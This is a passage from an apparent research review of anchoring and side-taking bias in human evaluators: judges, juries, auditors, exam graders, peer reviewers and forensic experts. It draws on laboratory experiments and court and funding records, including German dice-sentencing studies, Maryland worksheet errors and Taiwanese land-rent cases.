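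Perhaps some participants didn't believe the number was random. In the next experiment, participants threw the dice themselves and wrote the total on their own questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. Although 79% of these participants said the number was irrelevant to their decision, those who threw a nine still gave higher sentences than those who threw a three.

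In Englich's own account, the people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, though retellings often make them judges, and even Rachlinski and colleagues describe judges sentencing a robber. The seasoned judges and prosecutors took part in the earlier experiment, where they had only the researchers' word that the number was random. So the best evidence that lawyers follow a number they know to be meaningless comes from junior lawyers rather than judges. Both experiments also made participants compare the demand with their own view before choosing a sentence, which forces people to think about a number they might otherwise ignore.

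The dice experiment has no well-known direct replication. The most similar experiments come from the same group. In one, sentences in the rape case varied with whether a journalist asked if the sentence would be higher or lower than one year or than three years. In another, a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!", with a similar result. The dice paper attributes the effect to selective accessibility, based on its last experiment. The failed replication by Harris and colleagues weakens that explanation, but the dice could still influence lawyers for some other reason.

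### Caps, units and the previous case

Rachlinski and colleagues also worried that judges who had to roll dice for a sentence might stop taking the study seriously. They therefore looked for numbers that come up naturally in court but contain no information about the case, and tested them on more than 600 judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

One such number is a cap on damages. Canada's Supreme Court limits awards for pain and suffering, and trial judges there know this, although the exact amount changes with inflation. In one experiment, 115 Canadian judges decided how much to award a plaintiff who had lasting headaches and a stiff neck after a traffic accident. Half of them read a reminder of the current cap, which was between $332,000 and $367,000 depending on the year. The median award was $57,500 without the reminder and $85,000 with it. An early report, LexBlog's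 *Anchors Aweigh* (2014), said that the reminder doubled awards, which matches the results for the first year's judges but not the full sample. In a similar experiment with 65 newly elected New York judges, an invented cap of $750,000 raised the median award from $100,000 to $250,000, even though none of the judges wanted to award more than the cap.

Almost all of the Canadian effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that judges took this as a sign that the defendant feared a very large award. But each version went to judges at a different year's conference. The judges who saw no reminder all read the same case, yet their median award ranged from $45,000 in one year to $87,500 in another. With 14 to 26 judges in each group, differences between the years could have produced much of the pattern.

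Another experiment varied only the unit of time in which American judges gave a sentence. They read about a man who had stabbed someone to death in a bar and pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. The 71 judges who answered in years averaged 9.7 years, while the 60 who answered in months averaged 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. This is framing in the strict sense, since anyone can convert years to months. Some American courts use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so the word "years" might have made the crime seem worse. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the whole range of sentences shifted and every judge knows that manslaughter is serious. They also don't conclude that courts that normally use months are more lenient, because judges probably get used to their own unit.

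A judge's own previous decision can act as an anchor too. Three groups of judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a lesser crime. The lesser crime was a threat with an unloaded gun in the military judges' version and an assault in the others'. Half of each group sentenced the manslaughter first. The table gives the average sentences in years.

| Judges | Lesser crime, sentenced first | Lesser crime, after manslaughter | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, after lesser crime |
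|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| Arizona | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Dutch | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

In all three groups, judges gave a longer sentence for the lesser crime if they had just sentenced someone for a killing. The manslaughter sentence changed significantly only among the military judges. Arizona law sets a presumptive sentence of 10.5 years for this manslaughter, which may explain why the Arizona judges' sentences for it didn't change significantly. But the law also sets a presumptive sentence for the assault, and the judges' sentences for that still changed. Only someone who can choose the order of the cases can gain from this sort of anchor, but it is the cleanest evidence in the set because it is hard to see what one defendant's crime could reveal about another's.

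In the final experiment, 242 judges in Ohio considered the case of a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm. He testified that "a victim like me" had won money on a television show. According to the materials, the judge had already ruled the remark irrelevant. The median award was $500,000 when he said the amount was $150,000, $750,000 when he gave no amount, and $1 million when he said it was $10 million.

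The anchoring index is (1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10,000,000 − 150,000), or about 0.05. This is far lower than the 0.36 in the classic wheel experiment because the $10 million anchor is so large, even though that group's median award was twice that of the $150,000 group. The upward effect is also less certain than the downward one, because the $10 million group did not differ significantly from the group given no amount when the researchers compared all the awards instead of the medians.

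Half of the Ohio judges also read about three real awards that courts had upheld: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg and severe back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with brain damage. Rachlinski and colleagues hoped that these examples would give judges a reliable scale. Among judges who read them, the median award was $750,000 after the low anchor and $1 million after either the high anchor or no anchor. The examples removed the gap between the high anchor and no anchor, but the low anchor lowered the median award by as much as before, and awards were higher overall. Even sensible examples act as anchors, so an interested party would want to choose them.

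### Can a demand be too high?

Trial lawyers have long worried that a greedy request will annoy the jury. Marti and Wissler (2000) found some support for this, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*. Their mock jurors considered requests of $1.5 million, $15 million and $25 million for pain and suffering. They awarded more when the request was $15 million than when it was $1.5 million, but they reacted badly to $25 million and saw it as overreaching. Bystranowski and colleagues say researchers call this a boomerang effect, in which an absurd number damages the plaintiff's credibility and lowers the award. As evidence against the effect, they cite Chapman and Bornstein, who found that awards kept rising with requests of up to $1 billion, and a 2016 study by Campbell and colleagues.

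The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In Marti and Wissler's experiment, the boomerang reduced awards below those that followed the $15 million request, but the lowest awards still followed the $1.5 million request. It's also unclear what makes a demand absurd. If $25 million backfires in one case and $1 billion doesn't in another, the size of the number can't be the only factor. The injury must matter, and the lawyer's reasons might too.

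The bigger risk may be losing the case altogether. JD Supra's *Damages* describes later work in which Campbell tested low, medium and high requests in several cases. In some of them, Campbell found a "cliff", where a very high request made jurors less likely to hold the defendant liable. In one case the plaintiff's win rate fell by 10 percent. A request's value to a plaintiff is roughly the chance of winning multiplied by the award, so if the chance falls by a tenth, the award has to rise by 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11%, to break even. Many requests in these experiments raised awards by much more than that, so a high request can be worthwhile despite a small loss of credibility, but not if it sharply lowers the chance of winning.

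Most of the experiments with judges could not have shown whether a very large request makes a finding of liability less likely, because the defendant had already admitted liability and only the amount remained open. Chapman and Bornstein asked about the defendant's responsibility and found that people held the defendant more responsible when the request rose from $20,000 to $5 million. The evidence therefore favors asking for a lot, up to a limit that depends on the case and that nobody can calculate in advance. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes Bystranowski and colleagues, who similarly recommend a demand that is high "but not absurdly high". The average effect they found across legal studies does not show where that limit lies.

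### What a written case leaves out

Real jurors argue before they agree on an award, but participants in the vignette experiments mostly decide alone. The imaginary foreman in the experiment by Reyna and colleagues is a poor substitute for deliberation because participants can't answer him. Other jurors might point out that a demand is ridiculous, or they might all start from the same number and reinforce it. Shari Diamond and colleagues (2011), who analysed videotapes of actual deliberations, think the danger from lawyers' numbers is overstated. In a real trial, the defence can also reply with its own number, which many of these experiments don't allow.

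Answers to a questionnaire also have no consequences for real defendants. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that their Canadian judges probably cared less about accuracy than they would have in court, and may have been looking for an easy cue. However, Englich cites laboratory research in which people who were more motivated to be accurate were no less prone to anchoring. Higher stakes might therefore not help judges ignore a number, even if they make judges work harder.

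A trial also provides far more evidence than a one-page summary. This is a fair criticism of the damages experiments, which gave judges only a few paragraphs about the injury. It applies less to the German cases, which included expert opinions and statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses, and which participants rated as realistic and complete. Experienced judges who read the shoplifting file still reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months. Even with a complete file, judges' decisions evidently vary enough for an anchor to influence them.

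Finally, a higher court can correct a real decision, as the Texas Supreme Court did when it ordered a new trial over the $38.8 million award. Appeals are better at catching extraordinary results than ordinary ones. If a prosecutor's demand adds a few months to a shoplifter's probation, the sentence is still well within the range that other judges gave for the same file, so an appeal court would have little reason to suspect an error.

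## Experiments with auditors, graders and paid experts

Auditors, graders and expert witnesses receive less obvious suggestions than those of a lawyer seeking a large award, who has to name the sum in open court. An auditor may read the client's own rating of a problem, an examiner may see a colleague's mark on the script, and an expert may be told which side is paying but given no number. Not all of these suggestions are anchors, and some come from people who have nothing to gain.

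### Auditors and the client's figures

Auditors can hardly avoid the client's numbers, since their job is to check them. In 1982, Kinney and Uecker studied two routine audit tasks. In analytical review, an auditor estimates what a figure in the accounts should be and investigates if the recorded figure, or book value, is far from that estimate. The book value, supplied by the client, is the suggested number. In compliance testing, the auditor checks a sample of transactions to see how often staff failed to follow a control. In both tasks, the judgments were consistent with starting from a number and adjusting too little.

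Anchoring is a particular problem in analytical review because auditors look for gaps between the book value and the value they expected. Suppose a client's books show sales of $12 million, and the auditor investigates any gap above $1.5 million. Without seeing the book value, the auditor would expect $10 million and investigate the $2 million gap. If seeing the book value moves that expectation a third of the way toward $12 million, the auditor expects about $10.7 million, so the gap is only $1.3 million and the auditor doesn't investigate. Kinney and Uecker therefore stressed that it may be important to form an expectation without considering the book value. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, a more recent experiment, found signs of anchoring among Swiss auditors, but its sample was small and its tasks were much simpler than a real audit.

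In the experiment by Earley and colleagues, the suggestion was management's own label for how severe the control problems were. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, then in force, the auditor reported on an assessment of the controls that management had already made. Earley and colleagues attribute the label's influence to the "curse of knowledge", the inability to ignore information that one has already processed.

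Management's label had less influence on auditors who had to evaluate and write down how likely each problem was to affect the financial statements and how large the effect would be. This may be because they had to build a severity rating from its parts, whereas someone who starts with management's label may only ask whether it seems acceptable. Experience may help too. Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, found that relevant audit experience reduced bias among auditors in Sydney who were evaluating internal controls, although the bias in that study came from knowing how things had turned out.

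Managers don't seem to have laxer standards than auditors in general. The dissertation *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments* found no significant difference between managers' and auditors' judgments of how effective a set of controls was. That finding may not apply to managers who rate the controls of the company that pays them.

Management has more room to sway accounting estimates, because some assets have no market price to check them against. The PCAOB has acknowledged that auditors who develop their own estimate are probably less exposed to management's bias. Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?* They found that auditors were less susceptible to management's influence when they made their own estimate after hearing what management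 preferred, but those who made their estimate first were still susceptible.

This casts doubt on Kinney and Uecker's advice, and on the common-sense idea that people should commit to an opinion before hearing anyone else's. *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management Preferences?*, a later version of the study, attributes the result to recency, the tendency to give more weight to the latest information. In a supplementary experiment, auditors made no estimate of their own, and earlier information carried more weight. An early estimate may therefore protect an auditor only if it is hard to revise once management has spoken.

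Management can also influence an estimate by how it groups the possible outcomes. Nate Newton, Christopher Wolfe and Brian Fitzgerald asked practising auditors to estimate a fictional company's expenses from a fire at the end of the year. They were studying partition dependence, people's tendency to spread probability too evenly over the categories they are given. Because of this tendency, management can make expensive outcomes seem more likely by splitting one into three, or less likely by merging three into one. Hunter reports in *Outside Auditors and the Inside Truth* that management's information could influence and mislead the auditors. This regrouping is framing, because the possible outcomes stay the same.

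### Graders and an earlier mark

The second examiner of an exam script sometimes sees the first examiner's mark. That mark deserves some weight, because the first examiner normally has no stake in the result. But averaging the two marks is a problem if the second examiner has seen the first one.

Suppose both examiners are equally reliable, with independent errors of variance *s*². If neither sees the other's mark, the average of the two has an error variance of 0.5*s*². If the second examiner instead sees the first mark and moves halfway toward it, which is the best policy for producing a single accurate mark, the two marks end up half as far apart and inter-judge agreement improves. But the average becomes less accurate, because it now gives the first examiner's opinion three quarters of the weight, which raises its error variance to (0.75² + 0.25²)*s*², or about 0.63*s*².

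Researchers have run a very similar experiment in peer review, where several experts score the same piece of work. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and 47% then changed their own (described in Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023, *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*). The other reviewers were fictitious, so their scores contained no real information, but the people who saw them couldn't have known that. However, a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine learning conference, found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

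Liu and colleagues studied a different anchor, the reviewer's own first score. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise the score. Authors often complain that even a strong reply doesn't change their score. To test whether anchoring was the cause, Liu and colleagues recruited 108 researchers, most of them PhD students, and had each review the same invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products in online shops.

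Half of the reviewers saw an animated chart of the paper's main result, in which the software raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other half, the animation was stuck on its first frame, which showed a rise to only 2.23. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them edit their reviews. Blaming the technology gave reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors for the mistake.

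| Average score | Stuck chart, before correction | Same reviewers, after correction | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation, or how well the evidence supports the conclusions (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Anchored reviewers were expected to give lower final scores than the group that saw the working chart from the start. Instead, they caught up completely on the evaluation score and closed three quarters of the gap on the overall score. Neither remaining difference was significant.

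However, the overall score is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. With 54 reviewers in each group, a standard calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 points or more. The stuck chart had initially lowered scores by only 0.52 points, so the trial might have missed anchoring even if no reviewer had changed an overall score. The evaluation score is more informative because its confidence interval excludes a remaining gap as large as the original, though not a smaller one.

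Even without anchoring, only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score after the correction, while 22 changed their evaluation score. Some said they couldn't tell whether even the better result was impressive. A reviewer who leaves a score unchanged may therefore have accepted the correction but thought it didn't matter much. Unsure reviewers may behave differently. Those with low confidence averaged 5.62 after the correction, compared with 6.15 for similar reviewers who had seen the working chart, but there were only 13 in each group.

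If the null result is real, several features of the trial could explain why these reviewers didn't show an effect so common elsewhere. They knew exactly what was wrong with their first score, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether management's rating is wrong. The correction related directly to one item of the review form, and nobody wanted a particular result. Liu and colleagues add that real reviewers may defend their first score because colleagues can see it, which wasn't the case in their experiment.

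The result does not fit easily with the theory of insufficient adjustment, because that theory is most convincing for self-generated starting points, such as a score based on a broken chart.

### Working for one side

Auditors' clients choose and pay them, so who the client is might influence their judgment even when no one suggests a number. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. The company in each case proposed an accounting treatment that the researchers had designed to push the limits of acceptable practice. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor who was considering investing in it.

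Auditors working for the firm approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a modest effect (*d* of about 0.37). Whether accounting complies with the rules doesn't depend on whom the auditor works for, so at least one group was getting some cases wrong. The auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. But these auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

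Moore and colleagues also varied whether auditors first assessed the firm's accounting or first worked out the right accounting for themselves. The order made no significant difference, possibly because the firm's proposals were so aggressive that auditors rejected nearly three quarters of them. Order might still matter when management proposes something more reasonable.

In two further experiments, members of the public negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each buyer and seller had an agent, who commented on the value their client had put on the company. The agents then gave the experimenter a private estimate and earned $3 extra if it came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors. The panel's value was $14 million. Although the bonus rewarded honesty, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

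Anchoring on the client's number could explain some of this. Agents' private estimates were strongly correlated with their clients' valuations (0.63). But the two sides still differed significantly after Moore and colleagues controlled for those valuations, so being on a side seems to have influenced the estimates as well.

Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gain, and some could win future business from the client. The bias did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on a flat fee favoured their own side. With only 56 agents spread over six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a bias that does not need a financial motive is relevant to LLM judges, which are not paid but can be assigned a side by one line in a prompt.

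Agents also underestimated their own bias. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. In the other experiment, all agents received a flat fee, and some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The two sides' estimates still differed by $5.2 million, and getting to know the client did not significantly increase the bias. When the agents could bet that their private estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

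Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors cannot psychologically remain objective under the existing system. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* disputes this. In its experiment, the self-serving bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to conform to group goals. Loyalty to a profession might therefore offset loyalty to a client if the profession's goals favour objectivity.

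### Experts who know who hired them

Expert witnesses for opposing sides often disagree, but lawyers choose their experts, so the disagreement might exist before anyone is hired. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that only an experiment can separate the effect of being hired from the lawyer's choice of expert. In one such experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to the prosecution or the defence and paid them to score the same files on sex offenders.

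*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the experts attended a two-day workshop on the scoring instruments and agreed in return to do paid consulting for a state agency. Weeks later they met a real lawyer, who pretended to hire them. The lawyer did not suggest a score. But according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), he told the defence's experts that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and the prosecution's experts that the offenders it brings to trial are more dangerous than most. He also hinted at future work for both groups.

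Experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they worked for the defense, though not every expert showed a bias. The largest difference had a *d* of 0.85. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

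The experiment shows that the hiring affected the scores, but not how much each part of the hiring contributed. Each expert learned who the client was, heard a short argument about offenders in general and had a reason to hope for more work. The prosecution lawyer's remark contained some information, if the expert believed it, although general claims about offenders should not change the score for a particular file. The experiments by Moore and colleagues make it plausible that simply being assigned a side would have been enough to affect the scores.

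In later surveys, described in the researchers' project report on Grantome, all the participants considered allegiance a problem in their field, but most thought they were fairly free of it themselves. Older clinicians believed that younger ones were more vulnerable, and those in the public sector worried about those in private practice. Asking experts whether they can be impartial is therefore unlikely to identify the biased ones, whereas experts who don't know which side is paying them can't favour it.

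In real cases, experts can choose which side to work for, and this can add to the effect of being hired. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence.

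In the most recent experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They did so while imagining that they worked for the defence, for the court, or for the lawyers who represent the victim alongside the prosecution. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between roles, but allegiance had a subtler effect. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those on the victim's side did. Using a structured method that compares each piece of evidence with every competing explanation made no significant difference.

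These participants received a small voucher and had no client to please, which may explain why their ratings stayed level. Otzipka and Volbert report that Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance by giving participants letters from one side, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not produce it with similar letters. Allegiance is evidently harder to produce in mock experts than in professionals who think they have a real client.

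### Standards, checking and pay

The three groups work under quite different conditions.

| Evaluator | Who supplies the standard | How checkable the answer is | Whether the interested party pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Regulators and standard-setters, but the client proposes how to apply the rules | Recorded transactions are checkable, many estimates are not | Yes |
| Conference reviewer | The conference, through its review form | A reported result is checkable, a paper's overall merit is not | No |
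| Forensic expert | The makers of the instrument, but the expert may choose how to report the score | Depends on the instrument | Yes |

Besides not being paid by authors, the reviewers differed from the forensic experts in their task, the correction they received and the absence of anyone who wanted a particular score, so their good result may not be due to pay. Comparisons within a single study are more useful, and they support checkability more than pay as the explanation.

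The forensic experts used two instruments. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and requires judgments such as whether someone is "glib". The Static-99R is a more standardised tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Allegiance was clearer on the PCL-R, and the difference on the Static-99R was significant for only one of the four offenders. Research on child witnesses suggests a similar pattern. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* says that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed, because experts on both sides can see when an interview with a child is obviously bad.

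Even when a score can be checked, an expert can still choose the standard used to interpret it. To turn a Static-99R score into a risk estimate, an evaluator compares it with how often other offenders reoffended, and there is more than one comparison group to choose from. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, defence evaluators were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates from routine samples, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates from high-risk samples. Two experts can therefore agree on an offender's score and still give the court very different risk estimates, and a court that rechecked the scoring would find no mistake.

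## Records of real sentences, awards and reviews

Most people in the experiments above knew that their answers wouldn't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. Records from courts and funding bodies could show whether suggested numbers also influence decisions with real consequences. The main obstacle is that nobody assigns those numbers at random. Plaintiffs with worse injuries ask for more, and they would receive more even from a judge who never saw the demand.

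Suppose one plaintiff demands $200,000 for an injury worth $100,000, and another demands $2 million for an injury worth $1 million. A judge who ignores both demands and values both injuries correctly awards $100,000 and $1 million. The formula for the anchoring index gives (1,000,000 − 100,000) / (2,000,000 − 200,000), or 0.5. That is higher than the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune, although the demands had no influence. Researchers can try to compare similar cases, but court files leave out much of what the judge saw. Settlements make the comparison harder, because an extreme demand may be why a case reached a verdict instead of settling.

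Researchers disagree about how much the existing records prove. Bystranowski and colleagues cite six observational studies as further support for anchoring in real rulings. Chang, Chen and Lin (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Anchoring Effect in Real Litigation*, call the evidence from outside the laboratory scarce and inconclusive.

### Mistakes on sentencing worksheets

Arithmetic errors on Maryland's sentencing worksheets acted as nearly random anchors. The state's sentencing guidelines are voluntary. Court staff or lawyers fill in a worksheet that gives points for the crime and the offender's record, and a grid converts the points into a recommended range. About one worksheet in ten contained a calculation error, so some judges received a recommendation that was too high or too low for the case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used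 these errors to separate the recommendation's influence from judges' own views, which may agree with the guidelines anyway.

The 2011 working-paper version of the study compares the effect of an error in the recommendation with the ordinary correlation between recommendations and sentences. For drug crimes, the effect was about half as large as the correlation. For example, if sentences normally rise by eight months when the correct recommendation rises by ten, a mistake that adds ten months to the recommendation would add about four to the sentence. For violent crimes, the effect was again about half as large when the recommendation was too high, but it was larger when the recommendation was too low. For property crimes, the errors had no detectable effect. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges see so many property cases that they don't need the worksheet.

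As in the laboratory experiments, a number that was wrong for the case changed real sentences. But a simple correlation can mislead, because about half of it (and all of it for property crimes) seems to have had another source. Most likely, judges' own views on which crimes deserve more time often match the guidelines.

However, a judge who didn't know about the mistake had better reason to give weight to the worksheet than to a pair of dice, because the range normally reflects how the state wants judges to treat similar crimes. The study therefore can't separate anchoring from ordinary trust in an official document. Either way, errors in an official scoring scheme can affect the people it scores, even when judges are free to ignore the scheme.

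The errors may also not be perfectly random. If lawyers sometimes adjusted a total to fit a sentence they had already agreed on, the sentence would have caused the error. Lawyers might also have used an incorrect range when negotiating a guilty plea, in which case the number influenced them before it reached the judge. The effect on time in prison may be smaller than the effect on sentences, because the working paper reports tentative signs that parole boards counteracted what remained of the guidelines' influence.

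An official anchor can also help. According to *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, introducing guidelines in American states, including voluntary ones, can contribute to shorter sentences and smaller disparities between judges and between racial groups. Judges should agree more when they all start from the same range. But agreement doesn't protect a defendant whose worksheet contains a mistake, since another judge with the same worksheet would probably lean the same way.

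### What prosecutors recommend

Prosecutors' recommendations are harder to study because they depend on the seriousness of the crime. In 1975, Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni published data on how five judges in San Diego set bail. After the researchers adjusted for the defendant's background and the type of crime, the prosecutor's recommendation almost entirely determined the amount. Chang and colleagues point out that the data contained only 23 observations across 14 categories of crime. With so few cases, the prosecutors and judges may simply have been reacting to the same differences in seriousness.

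In a study of Chinese courts, Lin and colleagues found that prison terms, fines and probation periods all followed prosecutors' recommendations. The link may be weaker if the defendant has a lawyer, or if the court convicts the defendant of a different crime from the one the prosecutor proposed. Lin and colleagues interpret the pattern as anchoring. But a judge who treated recommendations purely as information would also rely on them less after changing the conviction, because a recommendation for one crime is less informative about the right sentence for another.

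Both studies are consistent with the German experiments, in which sentences moved toward a prosecutor's demand even though the case file stayed the same. But they can't provide a reliable estimate of how many months a real demand adds to a sentence.

### Rent for occupied land in Taiwan

Economists can partly account for a property's value by estimating it from the sales of similar properties, then checking whether a higher asking price still goes with a higher sale price. Bokhari and Geltner (2011) found that it did for commercial property in the United States. Other field evidence is weaker. Lambson and colleagues (2004) found only weak signs that buyers from expensive states overpaid for apartments in Phoenix. Dupas (2013) found no sign that subsidising antimalarial bed nets in Kenya made people less willing to pay a higher price for them later.

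Chang, Chen and Lin, in a later version of their paper, *Empirical Evidence of Anchoring Effect in Litigations*, applied this method to lawsuits against people who had occupied someone else's land in Taiwan. Courts there calculate what the occupier owes with a formula:

annual rent = land value × yield rate

The land value comes from official figures, so the judge mainly decides the yield rate, which the law limits to 10%, or 8% for farmland. Sale prices and rents were not public until August 2012, and neither side brought expert witnesses. Plaintiffs could therefore offer little evidence for the rate they claimed, which makes these claims less informative than most. On average, plaintiffs claimed 8% and judges awarded 6%.

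Chang and colleagues estimated the market yield rate for each piece of land from 60,530 sales and 364 leases. They then tested whether plaintiffs who claimed rates further above the market rate also received rates further above it. In 577 observations from 496 cases, each extra percentage point in the claim raised the award by about 0.58 percentage points.

A Taiwanese court can't award a higher rate than the plaintiff claims, so awards can rise with claims even when the judge's opinion doesn't change. For example, a judge who thinks every owner deserves 7% would award 5% to an owner who claims 5%, and 7% to one who claims 10%. Chang and colleagues correct for this by treating an award equal to the claim as a minimum, since the judge might have wanted to award more.

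They also checked whether information that the judge and the plaintiff had but the data lacked could explain the result. If it did, it should have pushed claims and awards in the same direction. Their model estimated that unrecorded factors pushed claims and awards in opposite directions, apparently because many plaintiffs claimed the legal maximum and judges were reluctant to grant those claims in full.

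Another problem is that Chang and colleagues subtract the estimated market rate from both the claim and the award. If the estimate is too low for a piece of land, both differences come out too high, so errors in the estimate can create a correlation by themselves. These errors may well be large, because the estimates rest on only 364 leases and correlate weakly with both claims (0.175) and awards (0.107). The analysis controls for the land's size, zoning and location, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this false correlation.

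For these reasons, 0.58 probably doesn't reliably measure how much stronger anchoring is in real courts. It is more than ten times the 0.05 among the Ohio judges who heard about a television award, partly because the judges' high anchor was an extreme $10 million, whereas a plaintiff in Taiwan can't claim much more than 10%.

Judges with less than the median experience followed claims more closely, while the claim had no significant effect on the more experienced half. A significant effect in only one half does not prove that the halves differ, but the pattern resembles the Maryland property cases, where familiarity also seemed to reduce a number's influence.

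The influence may have made some awards fairer. The official land values were so low that the court's rent was less than 80% of the estimated market rent in 499 of 568 observations. A plaintiff who persuaded the judge to accept a higher yield rate usually moved the compensation closer to market rent. An anchor can therefore offset another error, so removing it would not necessarily improve the result.

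### Inside the jury room

Recordings of deliberations show what jurors said about a lawyer's number, which court files don't. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Diamond, Murphy and colleagues (2011) studied 31 civil cases, involving 33 plaintiffs, in which real juries awarded damages. They tracked jurors' reactions to the amounts plaintiffs' lawyers requested and the amounts the defence conceded.

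The jurors often criticized the lawyers' requests and sometimes called them outrageous. They were especially hostile to requests for pain and suffering, which also had less influence than requests for losses backed by more objective evidence. Diamond and colleagues conclude that courts that forbid lawyers to suggest an amount for pain and suffering may overestimate how persuasive such suggestions are.

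The closer match for these losses is weak evidence that anchoring was stronger there. A request for medical costs is usually based on the same bills that the jury sees, so the award will be close to the request even if the lawyer's number has no influence. The closer match therefore does little to contradict the theory that numbers have most influence when the evidence gives jurors little help in choosing an amount. The weaker match for pain and suffering is more informative, since it suggests that jurors don't simply adopt whatever amount a lawyer names.

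Open criticism doesn't prove that a number had no effect, though. Most of the German lawyers who threw the loaded dice also said that the result was irrelevant to their decision. A jury might call a demand for $5 million absurd, settle on $1 million, and never learn that it would have awarded $400,000 if the lawyer had named no figure. The recordings can't show what a jury would have awarded without the demand, because each jury heard only one version of its case. Bystranowski and colleagues list this jury study as support for anchoring in real rulings, which is consistent with the jurors' criticism because a number can partly sway people who are sceptical of it.

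Deliberation may make the effect smaller in real juries than among mock jurors who decide alone, but the 31 cases can't show how much smaller. They also exclude juries that awarded nothing, so they can't show how often plaintiffs lost the whole case because they demanded too much.

### Research reviewers and other people's scores

The best field evidence on scores comes from a competition for medical research funding, because the researchers could randomise the suggested scores. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 real proposals. The reviewers first scored the proposals independently. Most then saw artificial scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own, while a control group saw none.

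The researchers varied whether the artificial scores were higher or lower than the reviewer's own, and whether they were attributed to someone in the same discipline. Reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time overall, and the other reviewer's discipline made no significant difference to how often they did so. This agrees with laboratory findings that a number from someone else can influence a professional who has already studied the case. It is also compatible with the trial in which a reviewer's own first score had no clear lasting effect, since people may give up their own number easily and still respond to a colleague's.

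The direction of the suggestion strongly affected whether reviewers changed their scores. Those who had given a very good score lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a very bad one raised it only 24% of the time. If only the reliability of a score mattered, reviewers should have been as willing to raise a score as to lower one. But a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may have a sound reason to keep a low score, because the other reviewers might have missed it.

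Suppose a risky proposal gets one very good score and one very bad score, and every revision moves a score by one point. On average, the good score falls by 0.64 points and the bad score rises by 0.24, so the proposal's mean score drops by 0.20. A safer proposal with two matching, middling scores doesn't have this disadvantage. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that committees could therefore favour conservative research even if their individual members want to take risks.

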